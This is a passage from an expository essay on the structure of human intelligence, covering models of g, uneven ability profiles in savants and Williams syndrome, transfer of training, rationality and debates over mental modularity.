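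These are good reasons to doubt that tests draw bonds at random from one well-mixed pool. They are weaker reasons to doubt the broader idea of overlap, because related bonds could form clusters that injury damages separately. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) revived the theory in a modern form in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013) wrote in *Measuring mental capacity* that this version could compete "on equal terms" with Spearman's theory on the existing data.

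### Abilities that help each other grow

In Thomson's model, the tests correlate because they use the same processes. Van der Maas and colleagues showed that tests using entirely separate processes could also correlate if those processes helped each other develop, an effect called mutualism. For example, a child with a better short-term memory finds it easier to develop good strategies, and good strategies make short-term memory more efficient.

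They borrowed the mathematics from ecology, where it describes species that benefit each other:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

- xᵢ is the current level of process i, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing.
- aᵢ sets the speed of growth.
- Kᵢ is the level that the process would reach without help.
- Mᵢⱼ is how much process j helps process i. The sum Σ runs over all the other processes.

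Each process stops growing when its level, xᵢ, equals its own limit, Kᵢ, plus the contributions from the other processes, Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 processes each, and drew each process's limit independently. When the processes didn't help each other, the correlations were close to zero. When each process helped every other with a weight of 0.05, the correlations rose to about 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data well. With that weight, raising one process's limit by one unit raises its own final level by 1.14 units and each of the other 15 by 0.19. These effects are small, but every process receives 15 of them. The correlations stayed mostly positive even when the researchers made almost a fifth of the links harmful.

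In a further simulation, the processes did not help each other but had correlated limits, as they would if they all depended on a single biological resource. The pattern of correlations was almost the same. But with a single resource, everyone with high scores has them for the same reason. Under mutualism, one person may do well because of exceptional memory and another because of exceptional language, which in each case has improved their other abilities.

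Kovacs and Conway's 2016 process overlap theory is closer to Thomson's account, but without the random draw. In this theory, any test question needs several processes. Some deal with one kind of material, such as words or shapes, while others control attention and keep information in mind. Tests use different but overlapping sets of these control processes, and use them more often than the processes for any one kind of material.

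The theory also holds that strength in one kind of process can't make up for weakness in the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person's control of attention is good enough for half the questions on a verbal test and her vocabulary is good enough for 90 per cent. If the two are independent, she will answer about 45 per cent correctly, and even a perfect vocabulary would raise that only to 50 per cent. Poor control of attention would also hold her back on number and shape tests, so her scores on all three would tend to be low. The theory does not require any one process to be used in every test.

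### What could show that g is a cause

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* distinguishes psychometric g, which summarises correlations, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes them. The evidence for psychometric g is very strong. Psychometric g predicts education, job performance and health, and the g factors from independently constructed sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95. Jensen (1986) likewise reports in *g* that the g factors of quite different sets of tests correlate highly, provided that each set is large and varied.

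This close agreement doesn't favour a causal g over the alternatives. In Thomson's model, two large and varied sets of tests would both give good estimates of a person's average over all the bonds, so their results would agree closely. That average could also predict success at work, since work presumably draws on many of the same bonds.

More analysis of correlations is unlikely to decide the matter. van Bork et al. complain that most arguments for general factors compare models that are almost indistinguishable statistically but have radically different meanings. Some models do make different predictions. *Unidimensional factor models imply weaker partial correlations than zero-order correlations* (van Bork, Grasman and Waldorp, 2025) proved that if a single factor explains a set of tests, holding some of them constant must weaken the correlation between any two others. In the four-test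 example, holding C constant lowers the correlation between A and B from 0.56 to 0.45. A correlation that grew stronger would count against a single factor. But Thomson's model passes this check whenever Spearman's does, because it gives the same correlations.

The notes *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model (2010)* suggest looking beyond correlations. If four test scores reflected only one factor and random error, a person's true score on one test would determine their true scores on the other three. If the scores reflected thousands of bonds instead, it would not have to. But Spearman also allowed for real abilities specific to each test, which would let the true scores vary separately even if g existed.

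Finding the cause of g would be better evidence. Researchers have proposed processing speed, working memory and brain size, among others, but van der Maas and colleagues report that none had been generally accepted as the single cause. Brain size, for instance, correlates with intelligence at only about 0.4 among adults, according to Tredoux.

Experiments could also distinguish between the accounts, which make different predictions about what happens when someone improves one ability. Suppose teaching raises children's vocabulary without affecting g. Spearman's model then predicts no gain on unrelated tests. Thomson's predicts an immediate gain on any test that uses the improved bonds, while mutualism predicts that other abilities will grow faster afterwards. Process overlap theory predicts little effect outside verbal tests unless the teaching also improves the control of attention. Where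 experiments are impractical, researchers can follow children for years and check whether being ahead in one ability predicts later growth in another.

Studies of development give mutualism some support. In a 1949 study, test scores in the first three years of life had essentially no correlation with scores at 18, but the correlation rose through childhood and was high from the age of 11. The mutualism model reproduces this pattern because early differences fade and each process's limit matters more as the process approaches it. But tests for babies measure very different things from tests for adults, which could explain much of the result without mutualism. Psychometric g is about as well established as anything in psychology, but a single cause behind it is still only one of several plausible explanations.

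### Broad and narrow abilities

A single factor rarely fits a large set of tests exactly. In one Scottish sample, adults took the 11 parts of the Wechsler intelligence test, and g accounted for about 48 per cent of the variation in their scores. Copying patterns with blocks had a g loading of 0.70, and assembling cut-up pictures had one of 0.56. If g were all these two parts had in common, they would correlate at 0.39, but they correlated at 0.58, presumably because both involve working with shapes.

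Spearman had met the same problem in 1904. When he compared two Latin papers with two French papers, the corrected correlation was only 0.86, although it had been 1 elsewhere, so the papers in each language shared something that the other language's papers did not. Factors that a group of similar tests share are called group factors, and Spearman had reluctantly accepted them by 1927.

The psychologist Raymond Cattell, who had worked with Spearman, proposed two especially broad abilities. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, such as working out the next shape in a pattern. Crystallised intelligence is acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary. Fluid intelligence peaks in early adulthood, while crystallised intelligence tends to keep improving. Cattell and his student John Horn later added other broad abilities, including visual-spatial reasoning, auditory thinking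 and speed.

John Carroll's 1993 survey of factor-analytic studies arranged the results in three levels, with narrow abilities at the bottom, broad ones such as fluid and crystallised intelligence in the middle, and g at the top. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory combines this scheme with Cattell and Horn's, although their own version had no single factor at the top.

The hierarchy describes human test scores well, but it doesn't show what causes g. In a simulation with no general ability, van der Maas and colleagues divided their 16 processes into four groups and made processes help each other more within a group (0.08) than between groups (0.02). The simulated scores also had four group factors and a general factor above them.

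### Thurstone, Gardner and Sternberg

Several psychologists have argued that people have distinct intelligences and that g obscures them. In 1938, Louis Thurstone gave people 56 tests and identified seven primary mental abilities: verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, spatial ability, memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. At first he treated the abilities as independent and thought this refuted Spearman.

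Other psychometricians replied that factor analysis doesn't have a unique answer. Different sets of factors can reproduce the same correlations, and when others reanalysed Thurstone's data, they found that a general factor explained them as well. Thurstone later allowed his seven abilities to correlate. That weakened his case against Spearman considerably, because a factor analysis of correlated factors can produce a general factor. Something like his seven abilities now form the middle level of the CHC hierarchy.

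Howard Gardner's theory of separate intelligences fits the data less well. If the intelligences were independent, tests of different ones should have correlations near zero. In the Scottish sample, vocabulary correlated at 0.48 with arithmetic and at 0.45 with copying block patterns, although Gardner would assign these tests to three different intelligences. Music, another of Gardner's intelligences, correlated at 0.51 or more with every academic subject in Spearman's school.

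Gardner could answer that vocabulary and block-pattern tests both require people to understand instructions and concentrate, which might explain why the scores correlate. That may well be part of the explanation. His case is stronger for abilities that ordinary intelligence tests leave out. Even in Spearman's corrected figures, g accounted for only about half of the variation in musical ability and 19 per cent in judging weights. The evidence counts against fully independent intelligences, especially for language, mathematics and spatial reasoning, but g leaves much of the variation in some skills unexplained.

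Robert Sternberg divides intelligence into analytical, creative and practical kinds, and argues that conventional tests concentrate on the analytical kind. But his own measures of the three correlate strongly with each other, which suggests that they largely share a general factor. Defenders of g add that it predicts job performance across many occupations, where practical intelligence should matter most. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that g matters only in school, but it doesn't show that tests capture everything useful about a creative or practical person, because g predicts who will do better only on average and leaves large differences unexplained.

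### People with the same g

A g score doesn't show how even a person's abilities are. In the four-test example, people with exactly the same g still vary on test D with a standard deviation of 0.87, compared with 1 for everyone. They vary less on test A, with a standard deviation of 0.6, but someone could still easily be good at one test and poor at the other.

Spearman noticed that the best musician at the preparatory school was "far from standing high intellectually", although music and school subjects correlated strongly among the boys.

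## Uneven abilities within one person

Spearman's musician is less surprising than he sounds. If two tests correlate at 0.5 and scores follow a bell curve, people who score two standard deviations above average on one test will score, on average, 0.5 × 2, or one, standard deviation above average on the other. Their scores on the second test will vary around that point with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²), or 0.87. About one in eight will fall below average on the second test, and about one in eight will do at least as well on it as on the first. If the correlation were 0.8, only about one in 260 would fall below average.

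### Gaps between scores on IQ tests

The WAIS-IV, an edition of the Wechsler adult intelligence test, gives each person four index scores, for verbal comprehension, reasoning with shapes and patterns, working memory (keeping information in mind while using it) and processing speed. Each index has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Orsini, Pezzuti and Hulbert (2015), in *The Unitary Ability of IQ and Indexes in WAIS-IV*, calculated the gap between each person's highest and lowest index scores in the samples used to set the test's norms.

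| Gap between highest and lowest index | United States (estimated) | Italy (observed) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 20.5 | 22.6 |
| Half of people have at least | 19.7 | 22 |
| One in ten has at least | 32 | 36 |
| One in a hundred has at least | 44 | 50 |

The Italian figures come from the scores of 1,424 people. For the 1,800 Americans, Orsini and colleagues had only the published correlations between indexes, so they estimated the gaps from those. The same method gave an average gap of 23.1 for the Italians, close to the average from their actual scores, so the American estimates are probably close too.

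Their method also shows that correlations between the indexes even out a profile only slightly. With four scores, the average gap between the highest and lowest is about 2.06 × 15 × √(1 − r), where r is the average correlation. If the indexes were unrelated, the gap would be 31 points. The American figure of 20.5 implies an r of about 0.56. For the average gap to fall to 10, r would have to be about 0.9.

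Some of each gap is measurement error, because a person's scores vary from one sitting to the next. If two sittings of the same index correlated at 0.9, error would account for nearly a quarter of the variation in the difference between two indexes. The rest would reflect real differences in ability.

The gaps are wider between the ten tests that make up the IQ score, each of which has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. Pearson's *WAIS-IV Score Report* (2016), a sample from the test's publisher, shows someone who averages 15.4. He is above average on all ten tests, but he scores 19 at saying how two things are alike and 12 at visual puzzles. A spread of that size occurs in 48.9 per cent of people.

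Some clinical handbooks advise that an IQ score means little if the index scores are 23 or more points apart. Orsini and colleagues estimate that this rule would discount the IQ scores of 38.6 per cent of Americans. They trace the handbooks' error to a formula that uses the standard deviation of the index scores instead of the standard deviation of the gaps between them.

About 87 per cent of one gifted group exceeded the threshold. Orsini and colleagues take this as further evidence against the threshold, and deny that it shows gifted people to be more uneven. But they had estimated that 44 per cent of American children in general exceed it, so the gifted group does look more uneven. Selection may explain the difference, because one exceptional score is often enough for adults to call a child gifted, and the child's other scores will usually be closer to average.

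### Calendar savants

IQ tests don't include questions about calendars, so their norms cannot show how rare a profile like George's is. His profile is also unusual because low scores usually go together more closely than high ones. *Concurrent predictors of mathematics achievement for 9-year-old children with Williams syndrome* (Guimaraes and Mervis, 2024) cites a finding that scores on Wechsler tests correlate more strongly among people with estimated IQs below 78 than among people with higher IQs.

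Calendar skill can involve more than remembering dates. *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language Is Triggered* describes people who can name the weekday of 31 July 1914 and, just as quickly, list the years in which March begins on a Friday. They learn the regularities from a limited number of calendars and don't use an explicit procedure. George apparently did use one for distant years, since he subtracted multiples of 400.

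In *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences*, 712 of 2,744 autistic children had at least one reported exceptional talent, and these children had higher IQs on average than the others. Special talent and general ability tended to go together in this group, as they do in the wider population. This suggests that the popular picture of a savant as someone with a brilliant skill and very little else is misleading, at least for autistic children. However, the criterion for talent was loose, so a reported talent may fall well short of George's. Adults may also find it easier to notice a talent in a child who does better generally.

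Nobody has a well-tested explanation of savant skill. *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* lists several candidates, including close attention to detail, a tendency to look for rules and obsessive practice, but reports very little evidence for choosing between them. The role of practice matters most here because, if savants acquire their skills through thousands of hours of work, they are extreme specialists, and their profiles are weaker evidence about the abilities they started with.

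### Christopher and his languages

Christopher, born in 1962, cannot look after himself and finds it hard to do up a button, but he can read a passage in any of about 16 languages and translate it aloud into English. Smith and Tsimpli (1991), in *Linguistic modularity?*, report a verbal IQ of 89 and a performance IQ of 42 on tests that use pictures and puzzles. These two scores are 47 points apart. Only one American in a hundred has a gap of 44 or more, even across all four WAIS-IV indexes.

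His translations are less impressive than the number of languages suggests. Smith and Tsimpli judged him reasonably competent in French, German, Greek and Spanish, and fair in Norwegian, Polish and Portuguese. In other languages he often guessed. He added scientists and students to a Turkish passage about visiting new places on holiday, and translated the open drawers in an Italian story as "open cassettes". He started translating at once, went word by word, and didn't seem to mind when the result made no sense. He became distressed when asked to think about the whole passage first.

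Although Christopher translated mechanically, tests in English showed that his language was not cut off from his reasoning. He made two hasty mistakes on a test of matching sentences to pictures. He then read 35 short dialogues that depended on inference. In one, Mary is offered coffee and replies that it would keep her awake, and he correctly concluded that she had refused it. His only errors came when the question switched the speakers' names.

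Smith and Tsimpli later wrote a book about him, *The Mind of a Savant*, which argued that his case shows language to be independent of general intelligence. Bates (1997), in *On Language Savants and the Structure of the Mind*, made several objections:

- Christopher's non-verbal abilities correspond to those of a child between five and ten. Children learn most of their grammar between 18 months and three years, so he has more than enough general ability to learn it.
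- He spends most of his waking hours on languages. An ordinary person who did the same might learn as many words.
- His skill is mainly with vocabulary. He is weaker at word endings, and weaker still at sentence structure.

An experiment with Epun, a language that Smith and Tsimpli invented, supported the last point. They taught it to Christopher and four other people. Christopher was better than the others at irregular agreement patterns in the forms of words, but worse at arbitrary rules of sentence structure. He never mastered a peculiarity of the past tense that three of the others found very easy.

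Bates also asks whether Christopher is a language savant or a man with normal language and severely impaired spatial abilities. The second description fits his English well but seems to understate his ability in other languages. He scored 114 on a German vocabulary test and 110 on a French one, where 100 is average, and few English speakers with normal language could do that. Bates's objections are much stronger against the theory of a separate language faculty than against the claim that his abilities are extraordinarily uneven.

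Smith and Tsimpli also concluded that it is silly to assign anyone a single IQ. John Radford, an emeritus professor, replied in a letter to Times Higher Education that a man with one extremely strong little finger would not disprove the existence of all-round athletic ability. He is right that one exceptional person cannot overturn a correlation across thousands of people. But a single figure between 42 and 89 would still describe Christopher badly, because a reader would expect him to be poor at languages and perhaps able to fasten a button.

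### Williams syndrome

Unlike savant skill, Williams syndrome has a known genetic cause, so researchers can study the same uneven profile in many people. It occurs in about one in 7,500 births and results from the loss of 25 to 27 genes on chromosome 7. Most people with the syndrome have a mild intellectual disability and particular difficulty with spatial tasks, such as copying a pattern with blocks.

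*Early Communicative Development in Williams Syndrome* traces the early claims about the syndrome to 1985, when the neuroscientist Ursula Bellugi assessed a 14-year-old girl named Crystal and then two other adolescents. Their drawings were disorganised, but they spoke in complex sentences and had excellent vocabularies. The researchers described their language as "intact". Bellugi's group then compared six adolescents with Williams syndrome to a group with Down syndrome, matched for age and IQ. The Williams group did better on verbal tasks.

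Comparisons with Down syndrome made language in Williams syndrome look stronger than it was, because people with Down syndrome typically have language at or below the level of their other abilities. Comparisons with the general population show a much smaller contrast between language and other abilities in Williams syndrome. *Intelligence in Williams Syndrome Is Related to STX1A* reports an average verbal IQ of 71.1 and an average performance IQ of 65.8 in 65 people. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation, and both averages are very low.

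Those two totals don't show all of the unevenness, because the strengths and weaknesses don't divide neatly into verbal and non-verbal. The same 65 people did relatively well on vocabulary and on arranging pictures into a story, which counts towards performance IQ. They did poorly on arithmetic and repeating digits, which both count towards verbal IQ. In an earlier study of 44 children that Guimaraes and Mervis review, the average score was equivalent to 71 for vocabulary and 62 for arithmetic.

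Vocabulary also makes other language skills look better than they are. *Sequential egocentric navigation and reliance on landmarks in Williams syndrome* found that 18 people with the syndrome knew about as many words as typical nine-year-olds, but solved pattern puzzles like five- to seven-year-olds. Grammar was closer to the level of puzzle-solving. Grant, Valian and Karmiloff-Smith (2002), in *Is syntax intact in Williams syndrome?*, asked 14 people with an average age of 17 to repeat sentences containing relative clauses. The participants did only as well as typical five-year-olds. A review by Brock (2007), *Language abilities in Williams syndrome*, found little evidence that grammar, speech sounds or conversational skill were better than non-verbal ability would predict. Only the understanding of single words was relatively good.

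In *Logic and felicity in the face of intellectual disability*, Achimova, Musolino and colleagues (2026) tested 32 adults with Williams syndrome on words such as "some", "all" and "or". The adults scored close to the maximum when judging whether sentences were true, and above 90 per cent when judging whether a word was appropriate. Typical children can do much of this by about seven, which critics take as a sign that the tasks demand little. Achimova and colleagues reply, fairly, that people can learn something early even if the underlying computation is complex. But the adults tested have some general ability, so the result leaves open how much of it the computation needs. Achimova and colleagues also cite an analysis of 38 studies in which people with the syndrome had weaker grammar than typical children at the same mental level. People with Williams syndrome do have a fairly consistent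 pattern of uneven abilities, but it does not amount to normal language alongside a failure of everything else.

### Chess masters and memory champions

Practice can produce very uneven abilities in someone with no disability. In 1980 Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student of ordinary ability who could repeat nearly 80 random digits after about 230 hours of practice. He did it largely by treating groups of digits as running times. When the researchers gave him letters instead, he could remember only about six.

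Chess masters show the same pattern on a larger scale. For *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions to a master, a good club player and a beginner for five seconds each, then asked them to put the pieces back. With positions from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master's advantage disappeared. Chase and Simon concluded that he recognised familiar groups of pieces, or "chunks", and remembered each group as a unit, rather than having a better memory in general.

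The experiment tested only one master, so it could easily have missed a small difference. Fernand Gobet and Simon combined results from 13 studies in 1996 and found that stronger players do remember random positions slightly better. This corrects the original result but doesn't undermine its explanation, because someone who knows tens of thousands of chess patterns will recognise a few even in a random position. The advantage is still far smaller than with positions from real games.

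Chess skill is somewhat related to intelligence. A 2016 meta-analysis by Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.24 with fluid reasoning. By the calculation at the start of this section, players whose skill is two standard deviations above the average for players should be, on average, only about half a standard deviation above it in reasoning. The correlation might be higher in the whole population, because people who find chess very hard tend to give it up.

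### Whether training one ability improves others

Transfer is improvement on one task from learning another. If a single general ability produced all the others, and training could raise it, practice at something demanding should help with almost everything. Researchers have tested this prediction most often with training in chess, music and working memory.

In 2016, Giovanni Sala and Gobet combined 24 studies of chess lessons. Children who took the lessons gained about a third of a standard deviation more than other children on school and cognitive tests. But most of the studies did not give the comparison group a new activity, so the gain could have come from novelty or extra attention. John Jerrim and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 100 English primary schools and found no effect on mathematics a year after the lessons ended.

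The evidence on music lessons is similar. Sala and Gobet's 2020 analysis of 54 studies found a small average benefit, but it fell to about zero in studies with random assignment and an active comparison group. Emmanuel Bigand and Barbara Tillmann later reanalysed the evidence and found a small benefit, so music lessons may still have a modest effect.

In the best-known positive analysis of working memory training, published in 2015, Jacky Au and colleagues estimated that a few weeks of training raised fluid intelligence by the equivalent of three or four IQ points. In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme examined 145 comparisons and found that training improved performance on tasks like the ones people had practised. They found no convincing gain in reasoning or school subjects when the comparison group also did some form of training.

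These results make broad transfer from a short course look unlikely, but they don't refute g, which may be hard to change. They also don't settle whether abilities help each other grow, as mutualism holds. The student who practised recalling digits greatly improved his score but not his memory for letters, and people who practise working-memory tasks may likewise get better at the tasks without increasing their working-memory capacity.

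Schooling lasts much longer than these courses, and it does have broad effects. Using studies of more than 600,000 people, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018 that each additional year of education raises IQ by one to five points. But school teaches many things at once, including vocabulary and arithmetic that IQ tests measure directly, so the gain may be the sum of many narrow improvements.

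### Intelligent people who reason badly

The psychologist Keith Stanovich argues that IQ tests leave out much of what people mean by good thinking. He coined the word "dysrationalia" for a failure to think and act rationally despite adequate intelligence. He and Richard West compared students' susceptibility to well-known biases with their scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test that correlates strongly with g.

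Some biases were weaker in students with higher SAT scores. These students did better on many probability problems, and were better at judging whether a conclusion followed from its premises, regardless of whether they believed it. In one such problem, the premises are that all living things need water and that roses need water, and the conclusion is that roses are living things. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises.

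Other biases hardly varied with the scores. Able students were about as likely as others to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate, or to continue with a bad choice because they had already paid for it. They were also no better at avoiding myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence in favour of one's own side. In one experiment, Stanovich and West described a car that was unusually dangerous to other road users. Among the American students, 78 per cent wanted to ban it when it was a German car in America, but only 51 per cent thought that Germany should ban it when it was an American car.

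Stanovich's explanation is that intelligence helps when people realise that their first answer may be wrong and must then work out a better one. In the car experiment, each student saw only one version, so nothing prompted them to ask whether they would judge the other differently.

Critics doubt that rationality is as separate from intelligence as this suggests. A task with one or two questions measures an individual's bias poorly, and university students vary less in ability than the public does. Both would weaken any correlation between bias and intelligence. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak built a long test of rational thinking, and its total score correlated at about 0.7 with their measure of cognitive ability. In a review of the test, Ritchie questioned how much it adds to an ordinary intelligence test.

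A correlation of 0.7 means that dysrationalia in general is fairly rare among very intelligent people. Of people two standard deviations above average in intelligence, only about one in 40 should score below average on the rationality test as a whole. But a bias that is unrelated to intelligence may not be visible in the total score, and about half of these people would do worse than average on such a bias.

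## One general mechanism or many specialised ones

A mind made of separate parts would help explain how Christopher could read German but struggle to fasten a button. Psychologists call a part of the mind a module if it handles one kind of problem and works largely independently of the rest. They disagree about how many modules people have, partly because they use the word in different ways.

### What counts as a module

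The philosopher Jerry Fodor set the strictest standard in 1983. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists his nine marks of a module:

- It deals with a narrow range of inputs, such as faces.
- It runs automatically, whether or not the person wants it to.
- The rest of the mind has access to its results but not to its intermediate steps.
- It is fast, usually taking half a second or less.
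- It is encapsulated, meaning that it uses its inputs and its own stored information but can't consult anything else the person knows.
- Its outputs are fairly simple, such as "dog" rather than "proton".
- It has its own brain circuitry.
- Damage to it causes a characteristic pattern of failure.
- It develops on a characteristic timetable.

A module needs most of these features, and encapsulation is close to essential. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads on their ends point in different directions. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, so the knowledge that they are equal apparently doesn't reach the visual system. Fodor thought perception and language were modular but deciding what to believe was not, because anything a person knows might be relevant to it.

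A module is not the same as a brain region, because one region can serve several functions and one module could be spread over several regions. For example, the fusiform face area, which researchers once thought dealt only with faces, also responds to cars and birds.

A skill can be automatic without being an evolved module. Adults read words quickly and involuntarily, and brain damage can destroy reading while sparing speech. But writing is only about 5,000 years old, far too recent for evolution to have produced a mechanism for reading.

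In *Modularity in cognition* (2006), Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban propose a looser definition, in which a module is any mechanism specialised for a function. The claim that the mind consists of modules is much easier to show in this sense, but it rules out much less. In *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, David Pietraszewski and Annie Wertz recommend dropping the word. They think the dispute has lasted because one side uses it to mean specialisation and the other uses it to mean encapsulation.

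### The evolutionary argument for many specialists

In *Origins of domain specificity* (1994), the evolutionary psychologists Cosmides and Tooby argue that evolution must have equipped the human mind with many specialised mechanisms. They allow for some general ones, but think these could have guided behaviour successfully only alongside specialised ones.

Supporters of specialised mechanisms start from the claim that different problems need different solutions. Vervet monkeys climb a tree to escape a leopard, look up or dive into the bushes to avoid an eagle, and stand up to search the grass for a snake. They have a different alarm call for each, because with a single call they wouldn't know what to do. The monkeys therefore need three responses, but one mechanism might produce all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a similar objection by Richard Samuels, who suggests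 that a few general problem-solvers with a library of specialised programs might do as well as many specialised devices.

Cosmides and Tooby add that a general learner could never discover some of what it needs to know. Natural selection favours helping a relative if the helper's loss in reproductive success is less than the relative's gain multiplied by their relatedness, which is a half for full siblings. Suppose a girl would lose 1 unit by helping her brother, and he would gain 1.5. She should refuse, because half of 1.5 is only 0.75. But the same rule favours a brother and a mother who encourage her to help. Nothing the girl could observe in her lifetime would reveal the right answer, whereas natural selection acts on how well different tendencies do over thousands of generations.

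This is a good argument that people inherit some of their motives, but a weaker one for specialised reasoning, because hunger, fear and affection for relatives could all supply goals to a single general planner.

A general learner also faces too many possibilities. With ten possible actions at each of ten steps, there are ten billion sequences. If built-in knowledge rules out all but two actions at each step, only 1,024 remain. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that a system without built-in knowledge could not solve ordinary biological problems in time. Their argument assumes that the system examines every alternative, but a general learner could use experience to learn which alternatives are worth examining, as chess players do.

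In *Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010) pointed out that computers running general methods of reasoning had not become intelligent. Large language models have since weakened this evidence against general mechanisms, because similar training gives one network skills ranging from translation to research mathematics. But these models learn from text written by people, who had already worked out which of many possibilities were worth writing about.

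Cosmides and Tooby infer from these premises that selection favours specialists, just as it produced a heart to pump blood and a liver to remove poisons. The comparison with organs leaves open what the mind's specialists do. A heart pumps blood whether the animal is hunting or asleep, and the brain's parts might likewise specialise in jobs that every kind of task requires, such as memory or attention. *Domains, Brains and Evolution* tentatively suggests that selection could even produce fairly general mechanisms directly, when several related selection pressures act at the same time.

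### The four-card test

The best-known experimental evidence for an evolved, specialised mechanism comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards show A, T, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that every card with an A also has a 4. The answer is A and 7, because only an A paired with a number other than 4 would break the rule. Most people choose A and 4, or just A. According to *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking*, about 10 per cent get it right. Choosing at random from the 16 possible combinations of cards would succeed 6 per cent of the time.

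People do much better when the rule describes an exchange and breaking it means cheating. *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?* (Sperber and Girotto, 2002) describes a version by Cosmides in which the men of a tribe may eat cassava root, an aphrodisiac, only if they have a tattoo on their face. Most people correctly check the man eating cassava and the man with no tattoo. *Selective impairment of reasoning about social exchange* (Stone, Cosmides and colleagues, 2002) gives success rates of 65 to 80 per cent for such rules, even unfamiliar ones, compared with 5 to 30 per cent for abstract or factual rules. Cosmides argues that people do better because they have an evolved mechanism for detecting cheaters, without which exchange could not have survived as a way of life.

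Sperber and Girotto argue that the wording simply makes the right cards seem more relevant. In one experiment, a prince boasts that his country has no serious economic problems and claims that everyone of working age has a job. This claim has nothing to do with cheating, yet 70 per cent of people chose the right cards to check it. Only 25 per cent did when the prince said instead that people over 65 have no job. The boast makes people think of someone unemployed, who would disprove it, while the remark about older people doesn't make them think of a counterexample.

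Relevance also affects how people reason about rules for what someone must do. Girotto and colleagues used a rule that travellers to East Africa must have a cholera immunisation. When the rule was in force, 62 per cent of people chose the right cards. When people learned that the rule no longer applied but had to check whether misinformed travellers had obeyed it anyway, only 15 per cent chose the right cards.

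Fiddick et al. (2000) replied that when a specialised mechanism and a general one both apply to a problem, the specialised one takes over. If so, people could succeed with the prince's boast and still have a separate cheater detector. This is possible, but it makes the detector harder to test. In later, more informative experiments, Cosmides and colleagues found that people do not reliably look for violations that are accidental or don't benefit the violator, even though the other party loses just as much. Sperber and Girotto could answer that accidental violations also seem less relevant.

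Their alternative also relies on a specialised mechanism, since they attribute the sense of relevance to an evolved module for understanding what other people mean. But people could reason better about some subjects than others without having an evolved module for each. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that subject matter also affects how well language models reason, although they have no evolved module for detecting cheaters.

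### Problems that evolution never posed

People also play chess, write computer programs and learn calculus, none of which helped their ancestors survive. Cosmides and Tooby answer that people tackle these tasks with an assortment of mechanisms that evolved for other purposes, and that the results are "generally poor and uneven".

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, thought abstract intelligence was so useless to early humans that he attributed it to intelligent design. In *The cognitive niche*, Pinker (2010) offers two natural explanations. Reasoning about tools, plants, animals and other people was useful to hunter-gatherers, and humans can apply the same ways of thinking to abstract subjects by analogy. For example, people think of a price as rising and falling, as if it were an object.

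This theory explains where the materials for abstract thought might come from, but it also implies that humans have a quite general ability to find a useful analogy for almost any subject. It also has to explain how some people become extremely good at chess, even if the average person plays poorly.

Fodor argued that a mind made only of specialists would need something to decide which specialist receives each problem, and that part would have to deal with problems of every kind. Clark Barrett replied that specialists could share a workspace and each respond only to the problems that fit it, much as an enzyme binds only to certain molecules. That could work for recognising a face or a snake, but it is less clear how it would work for calculus, which no specialist evolved to recognise.

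### Brain damage and brain activity

If two abilities depend on different mechanisms, an injury should sometimes damage one and spare the other. Stone and colleagues tested R.M., a patient whose cycling accident had damaged several brain areas involved in social understanding. Uninjured people solved an average of 70 per cent of card problems, whether the problems were about safety precautions or social exchange. R.M. also solved 70 per cent of the precaution problems, but only 39 per cent of the social exchange problems.

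A single patient's results could always arise because one task is harder and suffers more from any injury. Stone and colleagues made this unlikely by matching the problems carefully for difficulty. Stronger evidence would come from a double dissociation, in which one patient has lost ability A but kept B, and another has lost B but kept A. Difficulty alone can't easily explain both patients, but nobody in the study had the reverse of R.M.'s problem. R.M. was also worse than the comparison patients at recognising words about mental states, so he may have lost a broader social ability rather than a cheater detector.

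Other abilities do show a double dissociation. The blog post *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* notes that some people can no longer tell faces apart but still recognise objects, and that a very few have the reverse problem.

Brain damage can also affect language and calculation separately. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three men who had lost most of their grammar after damage to the left side of the brain. The men had great difficulty with sentences in which word order shows who did what to whom, but they could still subtract, where the order of the numbers matters, and solve problems with brackets. Varley had earlier found that a man with similarly severe language loss could still reason about causes and about other people's beliefs. In 1982 Elizabeth Warrington described a doctor who could still speak and understand numbers after a brain haemorrhage but could no longer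 do simple sums reliably.

These cases show that adult calculation doesn't depend on intact grammar. They don't show that the two develop independently, because the patients had learned arithmetic with the help of language long before their injuries. They also don't show that evolution produced a calculation module, since brain damage can destroy reading while sparing other abilities, and reading is too recent an invention to have evolved its own module.

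Brain scans provide better evidence for a general mechanism. The neuroscientist John Duncan identified what he calls the multiple-demand network, a set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes that become more active as a task gets harder, across many different kinds of task. In 2013 Evelina Fedorenko, Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher scanned people during seven tasks, including arithmetic and remembering locations. The same regions generally responded more to the harder version of each task.

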